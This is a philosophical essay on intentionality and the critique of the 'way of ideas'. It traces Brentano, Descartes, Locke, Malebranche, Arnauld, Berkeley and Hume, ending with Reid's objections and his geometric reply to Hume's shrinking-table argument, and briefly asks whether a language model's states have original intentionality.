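# Intentionality without inner representations: the critique of the "way of ideas" and meaning in artificial systems

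## What it is for a thought to be about something

Intentionality, which philosophers also call aboutness, is the property of being about something or pointing at it. Thoughts, perceptions, hopes and fears have it. A man who looks at the stove sees a particular kettle. When he remembers a friend, his memory is about her, even if she lives on another continent or died years ago. When a noise wakes him at night and he fears a burglar, his fear is about a burglar, even if the cat made the noise and nobody has broken in.

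"Intentionality" is the technical word for being about something, and it has little to do with intending to do something. It comes from the Latin *tendere*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* compares the mind to a bow whose arrows can be aimed at different targets. Intending to make tea has intentionality, but so do believing that the water is hot and dreading the gas bill.

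Being about something is an odd property for anything to have. One stone can lie next to another, hit it, or warm it without being about it. An old and natural explanation of how thoughts can be about things is that minds contain inner representations that stand in for them, so that a person thinks about a kettle by means of a representation of it. Philosophers have argued over this explanation for centuries, partly because they have meant quite different things by an inner representation.

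### Brentano's thesis

The modern discussion starts with Franz Brentano's *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). Brentano used what he called the "intentional inexistence" of an object to distinguish the subject matter of psychology from that of physical science. "Every mental phenomenon includes something as object within itself", he wrote. When we love, we love something, and when we judge, we affirm or deny something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates three theses in the passage: mental states are directed at things other than themselves; those things have intentional inexistence; and all mental states, and only mental states, have intentionality.

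Brentano's term "inexistence" means that the object of a thought exists in the mental act itself. Because the word sounds like "non-existence", many readers have assumed that he was concerned with things that don't exist, such as unicorns, but the philosopher Tim Crane argues against this reading in *Brentano on intentionality*. Brentano held in 1874 that science can study only appearances, such as colours and sounds, and that appearances depend on minds. So he was not yet trying to explain how a thought can be about something that exists independently of the mind, such as a kettle.

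By 1911 he had changed his position, or so Crane reads him; 

PhilPapers' *Brentano* records that scholars still dispute whether he did. In an appendix of that year he wrote that the thinker must exist but that the object of his thinking "need not exist at all". Thinking is therefore at best "quasi-relational", resembling a relation in one respect. Whether the object exists in the act of thinking or out in the world matters beyond Brentano's biography. An object in the act exists whenever the act does, but it is hard to see how it could be a kettle, while an object in the world can be a kettle but might not exist.

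The claim that *all* mental states have intentionality is the most contested of the three. Some anxiety seems to be about nothing in particular, though the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality as the mark of the mental* answers that such anxiety at least concerns the anxious person. The debate over inner representations doesn't depend on the universal claim, only on the fact that many mental states are about things.

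### Object, content and vehicle

Suppose someone writes "The kettle is boiling" twice, once in blue ink and once in black. Both sentences are about the kettle, which is their *object*. Their *content* is the claim that it is boiling, which can be correct or incorrect. The *vehicle* is the physical thing that carries the content, in this case the ink on the page. So there are two vehicles, one content and one object. If the kettle is cold, both sentences are false because their content is false, not because the ink is defective.

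Suppose that the kettle was a wedding present, and that the writer adds "The wedding present is boiling". The object stays the same, but the content changes. Crane (2011), in *What is the Problem of Non-Existence?*, describes the content of a mental state as the way it represents its object. He adds a further element, the mode, which differs between believing, hoping and fearing that the kettle is boiling.

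It is easy to confuse a vehicle, such as a written word, with what it is about. The word "kettle" written in blue ink can refer to a kettle that isn't blue, and a brain state inside a man's skull can concern a friend in Lima. A mental vehicle, if there is one, might be a brain state, or in a computer, a vector of numbers. But philosophers dispute whether thoughts have vehicles in anything like the way sentences do, and the comparison with ink does not settle the question.

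### Four tests

Anyone who offers an account of aboutness has four things to explain:

1. Which object: why a state is about this thing and not another.
2. Error: how a state can be wrong.
3. Absence: how a state can concern what is absent or does not exist.
4. Aspect: how a state can present a thing under one aspect only.

If a factory makes two indistinguishable kettles and a man remembers the one he owned, a picture of it in his mind would resemble the other just as well. Likeness alone therefore cannot explain why his memory is about his own kettle rather than the other one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related puzzle about Ava, who believes that the French politician Lionel Jospin is a Socialist but has never seen him in person. Her belief is a state of hers, yet it seems essential to that belief that it is about a particular man somewhere else.

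The view that a state is about whatever caused it picks out the right kettle but makes error hard to explain. The cat caused the man's fear in the night, so on this view his fear was about the cat and he made no mistake. Causes may well belong in the account, but the account must also distinguish the causes that fix content from those that produce error.

A thought presents its object under a particular aspect. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are two names for the planet Venus, but Ava can believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is, because she takes Phosphorus to be a different planet. By contrast, if Jacques Chirac kicked Jospin, and Jospin was the Prime Minister, then Chirac kicked the Prime Minister, whatever Chirac knew. Gottlob Frege, the German logician, proposed in 1892 that a name has both a reference and a sense, which is a way of presenting the thing it refers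 to. Because the two names have the same reference but different senses, Ava can be rational and still not know that they name the same planet.

### Le Verrier and the planet Vulcan

It is much harder to explain how a thought can be about something that never existed than how it can be about a friend who has left the room. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier's calculations of an unseen planet's position led to the discovery of Neptune. He then turned to Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun moves round slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers later put the excess at 43 seconds of arc per century, as Sheehan and Misch relate. Le Verrier again proposed an unseen cause. In September 1859, according to MacTutor's *12th September*, he presented a paper to the Academy of Sciences attributing the excess to either an undiscovered planet inside Mercury's orbit or a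 belt of asteroids there. The planet came to be called Vulcan. Le Verrier computed an orbit for it and announced dates on which it should cross the face of the Sun. Observers searched for decades, but Vulcan does not exist. In 1915 Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for Mercury's motion without an extra planet.

What was Le Verrier thinking about? The obvious answer is Vulcan, and it causes trouble at once for anyone who says that aboutness is a relation between a thinker and a thing. Marchesi (2021), in *A Radical Relationist Solution to the Problem of Intentional Inexistence*, sets out the difficulty, following Crane, as three claims that look plausible one by one and cannot all be true:

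- Some thoughts are about things that do not exist.
- A relation can hold only between things that exist.
- Every thought is a relation between a thinker and what the thought is about.

Ordinary relations support the claim that a relation can hold only between things that exist. If Cleopatra kissed Caesar, then Caesar existed. But people admire Sherlock Holmes, who is fictional, and the astronomer Le Verrier looked for Vulcan, a planet that doesn't exist.

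One solution is to deny that anybody thinks about what does not exist. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates argues that a man who holds an opinion of nothing holds no opinion at all. This is hard to believe of Le Verrier, who published an orbit for a planet that does not exist. Bertrand Russell's theory of descriptions, from 1905, provides a weaker version. In Russell's theory, Le Verrier had the general thought that exactly one planet lies inside Mercury's orbit and that it disturbs Mercury. That thought is intelligible but false, and someone can think it without any particular planet existing.

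Crane thinks that this solution fails, and he asks how its defenders would explain thoughts about real things. If they say that such thoughts are about the things themselves, then Le Verrier's thoughts about Neptune differed in kind from his thoughts about Vulcan, although he arrived at both by much the same method and used the two names in the same way. If they say instead that every thought is about properties, such as being a planet or lying inside an orbit, they face the objection that a person who fears drowning fears an event, not a set of properties. The second objection seems stronger to me.

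The first requires a difference that philosophers will readily accept if they hold that a person's surroundings help determine what that person's thoughts are about.

Crane gives up the claim that every thought is a relation to its object. He keeps *reference* for the relation between a word or thought and an existing thing, and uses *aboutness* more broadly. "Vulcan" refers to nothing, yet Le Verrier thought about Vulcan, and it is true of Vulcan that he postulated it. As Marchesi describes the position, the thinker still stands in a relation to a content, which exists whether or not the object does. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel goes further and denies that the thinker is related to anything. On his view, to think of Vulcan is to think in a certain manner, Vulcan-ly, much as one walks slowly. Marchesi prefers to reject the principle that relations require existing things. He cites Graham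 Priest's complaint that philosophers infer this principle from cases like hitting, when what is true of one relation may not be true of all.

Treating Le Verrier's idea of Vulcan as the object of his thought would also keep the relation, since the idea existed, but it would give his thought the wrong object. In the report on Mercury that PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't* quotes, he wrote that "the mass sought should exist inside the orbit of Mercury". He was not searching for his idea, because he already had it and an idea has no mass.

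None of this rules out a relational account of seeing a kettle, since nobody sees a kettle that isn't there. The account runs into trouble when someone extends it to thought in general, because people can think about things that don't exist.

### Three roles for an inner representation

If the mind is aware of an idea of Vulcan instead of the planet itself, that idea is a *representation as object*, an inner item that the mind is aware of first and through which it is aware of anything else. Similarly, a porter who watches the street on a screen sees the screen and learns about the street from it. On the usual reading, John Locke's ideas are representations of this kind.

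A *representation as means* is an inner state by which a subject is aware of a thing, without being aware of that state. It is somewhat like a pair of spectacles, which a reader looks through to see the page, except that the inner state, unlike spectacles, is supposed to carry content. Thomas Aquinas gave something like this role to what he called species, the forms by which the mind knows things. Pinheiro da Silva emphasises in *Intention and Representation* that Aquinas denied that the species is what the intellect understands.

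A *representation as posit* is an inner state to which a theory assigns content because doing so helps to explain behaviour. For example, a psychologist might explain how a rat takes a short cut it has never taken before by positing a map of the maze in the rat's brain. The rat need not be aware of the map.

The claim that there are no inner representations means different things depending on whether representations are understood as objects, means or posits. If they are objects, the claim is that a man looking at a kettle sees the kettle without first being aware of an image of it. Finding a map in his brain would not refute that. If they are means, the claim is that no state with content makes him aware of the kettle, which someone can hold while granting that he needs a working brain to see. If they are posits, the claim is about explanation, and whether it holds depends on how well psychologists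 and neuroscientists can do without assigning content to inner states. A philosopher can therefore reject representations as objects and accept them as both means and posits. He can also accept them as useful scientific posits while denying that they make anyone aware of anything.

The word "representation" also has a looser use. Pinheiro da Silva quotes Crane's remark that it is "arguably just another word for the same phenomenon" as intentionality. Denying representation in this sense would mean denying that anyone ever thinks about anything, which the critics of inner representations do not intend.

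### Original and derived intentionality

The ink marks are about the kettle only because English speakers use them that way. If English had developed differently, the same marks might have been about a horse, or about nothing. Philosophers call this *derived* intentionality because the marks get it from those who use or interpret them. A state has *original* intentionality if it is about something in its own right, as the writer's belief about the kettle seems to be.

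The philosopher John Searle emphasized this contrast. Moisl, in *Original intentionality and linguistic meaning*, reports that Searle places original intentionality in the human head, and illustrates the derived kind with a thermostat that people describe as "wanting" to keep the temperature even. The illustration is a little loose, because talk of what a thermostat wants may be only a figure of speech, in which case nobody has given the thermostat any meaning. A stop sign, by contrast, does mean that drivers must stop, because a community uses it that way.

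Derived aboutness must ultimately come from something whose aboutness is not derived. Otherwise each source would need a further source, and it is hard to see how anything could come to be about anything. Most philosophers hold that the chain starts in minds, which raises the question of whether a language model's internal states are about the world in their own right or only as people interpret them.

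The question of whether a thought needs inner representations to be about something has three versions, from weakest to strongest. The first is whether a person can think about a kettle, a dead friend or a planet that never existed without first being aware of an idea of it. The second is whether they can do so without any inner state that has content and makes them aware of the thing. The third is whether a complete science of what they say and do could avoid assigning content to anything inside them.

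## Ideas as the immediate objects of the mind

In the seventeenth century, René Descartes and John Locke made "idea" a central word in the philosophy of mind. On the usual reading, both thought that a man looking at a kettle is immediately aware only of an idea in his own mind, and knows about the kettle through that idea. In the 1690s Edward Stillingfleet, the Bishop of Worcester, attacked Locke's "new way of ideas", and historians now use "way of ideas" for the whole tradition. Its followers hold that a person can think about a kettle, a dead friend or a missing planet only by first being aware of an idea of it.

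### Descartes's definitions

Descartes wrote in a 1642 letter that he could know what was outside him only through the ideas within him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes’ Theory of Ideas*, which quotes the letter, notes that he never published a worked-out theory, so readers have to assemble one from his books, letters and replies to critics.

For Descartes, an idea is a mode of thinking, a particular way in which a mind thinks, much as being round is a particular way in which a body takes up space. In the Third Meditation he compares ideas to images, with examples such as the thoughts of a man, a chimera, the sky, an angel and God. He means the comparison loosely, since an idea of God can hardly be a picture. Other thoughts contain something more than an idea. A man who fears a lion, for example, has an idea of the lion and is also afraid of it.

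Descartes defines "idea" twice in his replies to the critics of the *Meditations*. In one of them, *Reasons Which Establish the Existence of God*, an appendix to the Second Replies, he says that an idea is the form of a thought, and that he is conscious of the thought by immediately perceiving this form. Someone who thinks of the sky and then of an angel has two thoughts that differ in form, and he can tell which of them he is having. Descartes adds that he calls pictures in the brain ideas only in so far as they "inform the mind itself".

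The Third Replies answer Thomas Hobbes, who took ideas to be images and concluded that nobody has an idea of God. Descartes replied that he used the word "idea" to mean "whatever is immediately perceived by the mind". He even counted fear as an idea, because a frightened man perceives that he is afraid.

In both replies, the immediate object of perception seems to be the thinker's own thought. This is a fairly modest claim, since being immediately aware that one is thinking about a kettle does not imply being only indirectly aware of the kettle. But Descartes makes a stronger claim in the same appendix when he asks how anyone knows that the sky exists. He answers that seeing it is not enough, because vision affects the mind only as an idea in the mind. On his account, we have to suppose that the idea has a really existing cause and judge that this cause is the sky, so our knowledge of the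 sky depends on an inference from an idea.

### Formal and objective reality

The inference relies on a distinction Descartes draws in the Third Meditation. A thing's *formal reality* is the reality it has because it actually exists. An idea's *objective reality* is the reality it has because it represents something. The terminology is confusing today because "objective" here describes how a thing exists in thought, rather than in fact.

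The Sun has formal reality, while the winged horse Pegasus has none. But the ideas of the Sun and Pegasus have the same amount of formal reality, since each is a mode of somebody's mind, and they differ in what they represent. Descartes's distinction between formal and objective reality is close to the distinction between vehicle and content, except that he ranks objective reality in levels. An idea of a mode, such as a shape, has the least, an idea of a finite substance has more, and an idea of an infinite substance has the most.

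Descartes then adds that the cause of an idea must have at least as much formal reality as the idea has objective reality. His own mind has enough reality to cause the idea of a stone but not the idea of an infinite substance, so he concludes that God exists and caused that idea.

Johannes Caterus, the Dutch theologian who wrote the First Objections, replied that objective reality needs no cause. He argued that to say someone is thinking of the Sun is only to put a label on the Sun, and a label is not a further thing that needs a cause. Descartes answered with the example of a man who has an idea of a very intricate machine. We can reasonably ask how he got the idea, and the answer might be that he had seen such a machine or knew a great deal about mechanics. The example shows that the content of a thought needs explaining, but not that the explanation must be a cause with a matching level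 of reality, a claim few philosophers now accept.

### Locke's definitions

Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* appeared at the end of 1689. Near the beginning he apologises for using the word "idea" so often and says it stands for "whatsoever is the object of the understanding when a man thinks". He means it to cover what other writers called phantasms, notions and species, although Aquinas's species were not objects of this kind.

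In Book II, Locke uses "idea" for whatever the mind perceives in itself, or whatever is "the immediate object of perception, thought, or understanding". A snowball, for example, has the powers to produce in us the ideas of white, cold and round. Locke calls these powers qualities and locates them in the snowball, while the ideas are in us.

Book IV, in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2*, applies this to knowledge. Locke begins by asserting that the mind has "no other immediate object but its own ideas", and infers that our knowledge is only about them. For him, to know something is to perceive that ideas agree or disagree, as when a man sees that white is not black. Three chapters later he says that the mind does not know things immediately, but "only by the intervention of the ideas it has of them". In the last chapter he explains why ideas are needed. The things the mind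 considers, apart from itself, are not present to it, so it needs "a sign or representation of the thing it considers". He takes words, in turn, to be signs of the speaker's ideas, a doctrine that Wittgenstein's remarks on naming sensations challenge.

### The argument from absent things

Locke's explanation is also an argument, and it has two premises:

1. The mind can think only about what is present to it.
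2. Apart from the mind itself, the things it thinks about are not present to it.
3. So when it thinks about such a thing, something else must be present to it as a sign of that thing. This sign is an idea.

Locke's second premise covers a kettle on the stove as well as the natural examples, absent friends and distant cities, because none of these things is in the mind.

Locke's argument depends on what "present" means. Nicolas Malebranche, a French priest and follower of Descartes, wrote that when we see the Sun and the stars, the soul is not likely to leave the body and stroll about the heavens. Antoine Arnauld, a theologian who had written the Fourth Objections to the *Meditations*, replied in 1683 that Malebranche had confused two kinds of presence. A thing can be present in place, as a kettle is present in the kitchen, or present to the mind, which just means that someone is thinking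 of it. If Locke means presence in place, the stars are not present, but he has given no reason why a person can think only of what is near their mind. If he means presence to the mind, the stars are present whenever someone thinks of them, so his premise that they are not present is false.

Locke's conclusion also would not follow even if a man who remembers a friend in Lima did need something in him that stands for her. It might be a memory trace that he has never noticed and could not describe. Such a trace would be a representation as means, or a posit of psychology, but Locke needs an object of awareness.

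### The argument from causal distance

Locke's chapter on qualities contains the materials for a second argument. Bodies produce ideas in us by impulse, he says, and a distant body does not touch us, so tiny particles must travel from it to the eye and start a motion that the nerves carry to the brain. The argument runs:

1. A kettle affects the mind only through a chain of causes, from the light to the eye, the nerves and the brain.
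2. The mind is immediately aware only of what affects it immediately.
3. The kettle does not affect it immediately.
4. So the mind is immediately aware of something other than the kettle, namely an idea.

Nobody disputes the chain of causes, though we now know more about the physiology. The premise that connects causing with awareness is doubtful, because "immediately" has two senses in it. One event causes another immediately if nothing comes between them, and a person is immediately aware of a thing if he is not aware of it by being aware of something else. It is unclear why these should go together. The last event before a man sees a kettle is presumably something in his brain, and he is not aware of that. Locke himself observes that a painter can have a clear idea of white without ever having asked what causes it.

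A defender of ideas may answer that the idea comes at the end of the chain, after the brain event. But the defender then needs a further argument to show that the man perceives this last effect, since it could equally be his perceiving of the kettle. The causal chain does show that seeing depends on what happens inside the perceiver. This is important for any science of vision, and opponents of ideas can accept it.

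### The argument from changing appearances

The most famous argument for ideas concerns a table. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Academical or Sceptical Philosophy*, which is Section XII of his first *Enquiry* (1748), begins with what everybody naturally believes, that the white, hard table he sees exists whether or not anyone is looking at it. He claims that "the slightest philosophy" destroys this belief:

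1. As we move away from the table, the table we see seems to get smaller.
2. The real table does not change.
3. So what was present to the mind was only an image of the table.

Hume's conclusion does not follow, because a table can seem to shrink without shrinking. He needs the extra premise that whenever something seems to have a property, the perceiver is aware of something that actually has it. With that premise, when the table seems to shrink, the perceiver must be aware of something that does shrink. Since the table does not, that object must be an image.

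The argument depends entirely on the extra premise, which is false as a general rule. A friend can look tired when nobody is tired, and an oar can look bent in water when nothing is bent. A defender might restrict the rule to colours, shapes and sizes as they appear to the eye, but would then have to justify the restriction. Hume's example of the table does not justify it, because the angle that the table fills at the eye really does get smaller with distance. Thomas Reid later answered Hume along these lines, arguing that a real table ought to look smaller from further away.

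Hume's text makes the argument look even weaker. Three paragraphs earlier, he calls the bent oar, double vision and the varying look of things at different distances "trite" topics. He says they show only that reason must correct the senses by taking into account the medium, the distance and the state of the organ. The same seems true of the table. And even if a table seen from across the room were only an image, Hume would still have to show that "nothing can ever be present to the mind but an image or perception", including when the table looks exactly as it is. Hallucination, where there is no table at all, is a harder case for his opponents.

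Locke has a similar example, in which the same water feels cold to one hand and warm to the other. He infers that warmth as we feel it is not in the water, since the water cannot be both hot and cold. He explains the difference by saying that the water slows the motion of particles in one hand and speeds it up in the other. This challenges the belief that felt warmth is a simple property of water, but it does not obviously show that we feel an idea rather than the water. A person may be feeling the water with both hands and getting a poor measure of its temperature.

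### Resemblance, and two ways of losing the world

If the mind perceives only its own ideas, we need to explain what makes an idea of a kettle an idea *of* a kettle, and how anyone finds out whether it is accurate. Locke's answer starts from a distinction between primary and secondary qualities. Solidity, extension, figure, motion or rest, and number are primary. If you keep dividing a grain of wheat, every part still has them, even when the parts are too small to see. Colours, sounds, tastes and smells are secondary, and in the body itself they are only powers to produce ideas in us. Locke claims that ideas of primary qualities resemble the qualities that cause them, as the idea of round resembles the shape of a snowball, but that ideas of secondary qualities, such as the idea of white, resemble nothing in the body.

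Locke still counts the idea of white as real, because the mind cannot make simple ideas for itself. Things outside the mind must produce them, and the idea of white corresponds to whatever power in bodies regularly causes it. He therefore explains how ideas are tied to the world in two ways, by likeness and by regular causation. Likeness still cannot determine which of two identical kettles an idea represents. Error is also still hard to explain by causation, because if a strong lamp makes a grey kettle look white, the idea corresponds to a power that the kettle has under that lamp. Locke can say that the viewer misjudges the kettle, but the simple idea itself cannot be wrong.

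George Berkeley, in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), accepted that the objects of human knowledge are ideas but denied that ideas resemble anything outside any mind. He imagines an opponent who says that ideas are copies of such things, and answers that "an idea can be like nothing but an idea", and a colour or figure like nothing but another colour or figure. He then asks whether the supposed originals can be perceived. If they can, they are ideas too, and if they can't, he cannot see what it would mean for a colour to be like something invisible.

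This likeness principle is effective against anyone who thinks ideas have the colours and shapes we see. If the round, white thing I am immediately aware of is an idea, it is hard to say what an unperceivable thing would have to be like to resemble it. The principle is much less effective against someone who denies that representing requires resembling. On this view, a thought of something round no more needs to be round than a word needs to look like what it names.

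Berkeley concluded that kettles are collections of ideas and that nothing exists except minds and what they perceive. In a way, this allows people to perceive the kettle directly again, because what they perceive no longer stands for something else. Most people find the conclusion hard to accept, because they believe that the kettle would still be there if no mind perceived it.

Hume drew a sceptical conclusion instead. Whether external objects cause our perceptions is a question of fact, he says, and only experience can settle such questions. But if the mind never has anything present to it except perceptions, it can never observe a perception together with its external cause, so experience can't settle this one. He adds that perceptions in dreams and madness have no external causes. Descartes had appealed to God's truthfulness, but Hume thinks that if God guaranteed the senses, they would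 never deceive us, and that someone who doubts the external world will struggle to prove that God exists. Hume also thinks that if secondary qualities such as colour are in the mind, primary qualities such as extension and solidity must be too, since we get the idea of extension only from sight and touch. All that then remains of matter is an "unknown, inexplicable something".

Locke anticipated part of this problem. He asks how the mind, if it perceives only its own ideas, can know that they agree with things, and he appeals to the difference between looking at the Sun by day and thinking of it by night. He also tells anyone who says that it may all be a dream to compare dreaming of being in a fire with actually being in one. These are good reasons for someone already entitled to believe in the Sun and in fires, but they don't answer Hume, because on Locke's own account the difference between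 seeing and remembering is a difference between ideas.

Hume's scepticism about bodies therefore depends on the claim that only perceptions are ever present to the mind, which he supports with the argument about the table. Someone who rejects that argument keeps whatever reasons they had for believing that tables exist.

### Malebranche against Arnauld

Malebranche and Arnauld, who both claimed to follow Descartes, quarrelled for years over whether ideas are things the mind perceives or its acts of perceiving.

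In *The Search after Truth* (1674–75), Malebranche holds that ideas are distinct from acts of perceiving. He says that when a man sees the Sun, the immediate object of his mind is something closely united to his soul, not the Sun itself. He also argues that a man who imagines a golden mountain is thinking of something, and since nothingness has no properties, the idea of the mountain must exist even though the mountain does not. Ideas, he thinks, also have features that no state of a human mind could have. The idea of extension is infinite and the idea of a circle is general and unchanging, while a man's thoughts are finite, particular and brief. Malebranche concludes that these ideas exist in God, and that we see bodies by seeing God's ideas of them.

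Arnauld attacked the theory in *On True and False Ideas* (1683), where he takes the idea of an object and the perception of it to be the same thing. We call it a perception in relation to the soul, as a state of it, and an idea in relation to the object perceived, such as the Sun. He still used the language of objective reality, saying that the Sun is "objectively" in the mind of anyone who thinks of it. By this he meant that the person is thinking of the Sun, not that he has a second, mental Sun to look at. He regarded representative beings distinct from perceptions as an invention that explained nothing.

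Arnauld can also answer Malebranche's argument about infinity. A thought of something infinite need not itself be infinite, just as the word "enormous" need not be long. The golden mountain is harder for him to explain. He can say that the act of imagining exists and the mountain does not, but he still has to explain how an act can be directed at something that does not exist, and calling the act an idea does not explain this. Malebranche's view has a worse problem here, however, because it implies that a man thinking about a golden mountain is actually thinking about something eternal in God.

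Arnauld accepts inner states but rejects inner objects. In the terms used earlier, his ideas are much closer to representations as means than to representations as objects, except that a thinker can be aware of his own act of thinking. So one of the best-informed thinkers within the way of ideas offered a serious alternative to it.

### Did Descartes and Locke hold the view?

Descartes may have agreed with Arnauld. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two long-standing interpretations of his view. Representationalists hold that the immediate object of the idea of the Sun is purely mental, a third thing between the mind and the Sun. They cite Descartes's reply to Caterus, in which he says that this object is not an actual entity outside the intellect. Direct Realists, such as Steven Nadler in 1989, hold that the idea of the Sun is a mental operation directed at the Sun itself.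 In their view, the object is purely mental only in cases like Pegasus.

Both sides can quote Descartes in support. In his preface to the *Meditations* he warns that "idea" can mean either an operation of the intellect or the thing that this operation represents. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Theory of Ideas* counts as many as six kinds of entity that he calls ideas. It finds signs of both a "veil of perception" that hides external things and some kind of direct cognition. His definitions fit Arnauld's reading quite well. The passage about the sky fits it less well, although someone might infer that the sky exists from having a certain thought, even if that thought is not a picture they inspect.

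The historian John Yolton, in *Perceptual Acquaintance from Descartes to Reid* (1984), extended the Arnauldian reading to Locke. He argued that for Locke, to have an idea of a thing is simply to perceive or understand it, and that later readers invented the inner objects. The *Essay* contains evidence for this. Locke defines ideas as immediate objects in Book II, but in the same paragraph he calls them "sensations or perceptions in our understandings". In his chapter on memory, he says that they are nothing but actual perceptions and cease to exist when nobody perceives them. On this reading, "perceiving an idea" resembles "dancing a dance", where the dance is not a separate thing that the dancer acts on. Locke also says at the start of the *Essay* that he will not inquire into the essence of the mind, which makes it odd to credit him with a theory about mental entities.

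Yolton's critics point to the passages where Locke describes ideas as objects. Jonathan Bennett had already attributed a "veil-of-perception doctrine" to Locke, and Michael Ayers, in *Locke* (1991), took Locke's ideas to be sensory images. Locke calls the brain the mind's "presence-room", into which the nerves convey what comes from outside. In the preface to the fourth edition, he describes a determinate idea as an object that the mind has before it and sees in itself. He also argues that the mind needs a sign because the thing it is thinking about is not present, which makes little sense if an idea is just the act of thinking about that thing. He compares ideas with words, which a listener has to hear before he can learn anything from them.

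The critics seem to have the better case for Book IV, and Yolton has a reasonable one for parts of Book II. Locke may never have noticed that he needed to choose. If Yolton is right, an objection to inner objects does not apply to Locke, but it still applies to Malebranche, who argued for them at length, and to Hume, whose scepticism about bodies depends on them.

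## Reid's objections and the regress argument

Stillingfleet attacked Locke's "new way of ideas" while defending the doctrine of the Trinity against the deist John Toland, whose errors he thought rested on Locke's principles. He and Locke argued in print from 1697 to 1699. According to the encyclopedia entry *Stillingfleet, Edward (1635–1699)*, he complained that the new way left Locke unable to prove immortality or to explain how the persons of the Trinity are distinct. In the title of *The bishop of Worcester's answer to Mr. Locke's second letter*, Stillingfleet claimed to have proved Locke's notion of ideas inconsistent "with itself, and with the articles of the Christian faith". Locke conceded little, though he quietly changed some of his uses of "clear and distinct ideas" for the 1700 edition.

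Stillingfleet worried mainly about certainty in religion. Some seventy years later, the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid (1710–1796) attacked the whole tradition from Descartes to Hume for its account of perception. He did so first in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) and at greater length in *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), where the main arguments are in chapter 14 of the second essay.

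### What Reid denied

Reid did not deny that people perceive, remember and imagine, and he accepted calling those acts ideas. He says that when a man sees the moon, speakers of every language distinguish the man's mind, his act of seeing and the moon. Philosophers have added a fourth thing, an image of the moon in the mind, and made this the immediate object of his seeing. Reid calls this image "a creature of philosophy". It is a representation as object, and he asked why anyone should believe it exists.

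Reid knew that his position was close to Arnauld's. In the modernised text of the second essay, *The Powers we have by means of our External senses*, he praises Arnauld for treating ideas as acts of perceiving, but complains that Arnauld then tried to reconcile this with the common doctrine.

Reid first objects that there is no independent evidence for ideas. Locke had presumed that readers would grant that ideas exist, since everyone is conscious of them. Reid answers that he is conscious of perceiving and remembering, but not of any images that he perceives or remembers. Locke also thought that other people's words and actions show that they have ideas. Reid argues that this behavior shows instead that other people often perceive the same things he does, which would be impossible if what he perceived were in his own mind.

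Reid also considers an argument from Samuel Clarke, an English philosopher and ally of Newton. Clarke held that a soul can perceive only where it is present, so it must be present either to things or to images of them. Reid grants that nothing acts where it is not. But Clarke also needs the premise that in perception either the object acts on the mind or the mind acts on the object. Reid rejects both, and says that the walls of his room do nothing when he looks at them.

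Reid goes too far in denying that the wall affects him. In his notes to the *Essays*, William Hamilton points out that Reid himself thinks we perceive external things only when something makes an impression on our nerves and brain. Reid could have admitted that the wall affects him by reflecting light, and still asked why a man could not see what affects him from a distance.

Reid next objects that ideas explain nothing. He thinks they are attractive because they turn several puzzling abilities into one familiar one. It is hard to understand how a man can see a distant hill, remember a dead friend or imagine a golden mountain. If in each case he perceives something present in his mind, there seems to be less to explain. But two things can touch without either perceiving the other, so the man must also have a power to perceive what is present. Nobody can say how that power works, or why it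 should be limited to what is near.

A defender can reply that ideas at least supply an object of thought when the hill or the friend is absent. They do, but that object is not what the thought is about, since a man who misses his friend misses her and not his idea of her.

Finally, Reid argues that the theory leads to scepticism. Locke left people to infer the existence of bodies from ideas, Berkeley did away with bodies, and Hume did away with minds as well. Reid thought that Berkeley and Hume had reasoned well from a bad premise, and that their conclusions were a reason to give the premise up. This argument will persuade anyone who is more confident that tables exist than that he perceives only ideas, but it is unlikely to persuade Hume, who accepted his conclusion while admitting that it went against a natural instinct.

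Rejecting ideas as inner objects would not end scepticism either. Hamilton remarks that Hume could have made his case just as well if impressions and ideas were only states of mind. A sceptic can ask how someone knows that their act of seeing corresponds to anything outside them, whether or not an image comes in between. Reid removes one reason for doubt, the claim that people never perceive anything but images.

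### Hume's table

Hume argued from the premises that the table we see seems to shrink as we walk away and that the real table does not. Reid thought this argument contained more reasoning than he had found in any other author. In reply, he distinguishes real size, which people measure in feet or miles, from apparent size, which is the angle between two lines drawn from the eye to opposite edges of the object. The Sun's real diameter is many thousands of miles, but its apparent diameter is about 31 minutes of arc, roughly half a degree. Hume's first premise is about apparent size and his second is about real size, so they do not show that there are two tables.

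Suppose the table is 1.5 metres wide and stands square to a viewer with one eye closed. The angle it fills is twice the arctangent of half its width divided by its distance from the eye.

| Distance from the eye | Angle the real table must fill |
|---|---|
| 2 metres | 41.1° |
| 4 metres | 21.2° |
| 8 metres | 10.7° |
| 16 metres | 5.4° |

Every time the distance doubles, the angle roughly halves. Reid writes that apparent length varies "nearly in a reciprocal proportion to the distance". If the table still filled 41.1 degrees from eight metres away, it would have to be six metres wide. So a viewer who walked away from a table and found that its apparent length did not shrink would have good reason to think that the table itself had changed.

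Reid concludes that Hume's evidence actually supports the view that we see the real table. If the table were placed at a thousand distances and turned a thousand ways at each, we could use geometry to calculate its apparent size and shape in all million cases, and anyone who looked would see that size and shape. Painters and astronomers rely on the same rules, which Reid says have never failed.

This is good evidence that there is a real table, but weaker evidence that we see it without an intermediary. Locke could say that the table sends light to the eye and so produces an idea with the right apparent shape, and his theory would then make the same million predictions. In *Reid's response to Hume's perceptual relativity argument*, Falkenstein (2014) similarly thinks Reid shows that we have reason to believe external objects cause our perceptions, but not that we perceive those objects directly.

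Falkenstein also doubts that Hume confused two kinds of size. Berkeley measured visible size by counting the smallest points the eye can make out, and Falkenstein thinks Hume meant something similar. From across the room, the table we see has fewer of these points than it had close up, while the real table has lost no parts. On this reading, both premises are about numbers of parts, so Reid cannot object that Hume switches from one kind of size to another.

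But this version needs the assumption that a thing we see has only the parts we can make out. Someone who believes he sees the real table will say it has many parts he can't make out from the doorway. Unless Hume can rule this out without assuming that we see only images, the new version does not help him much.

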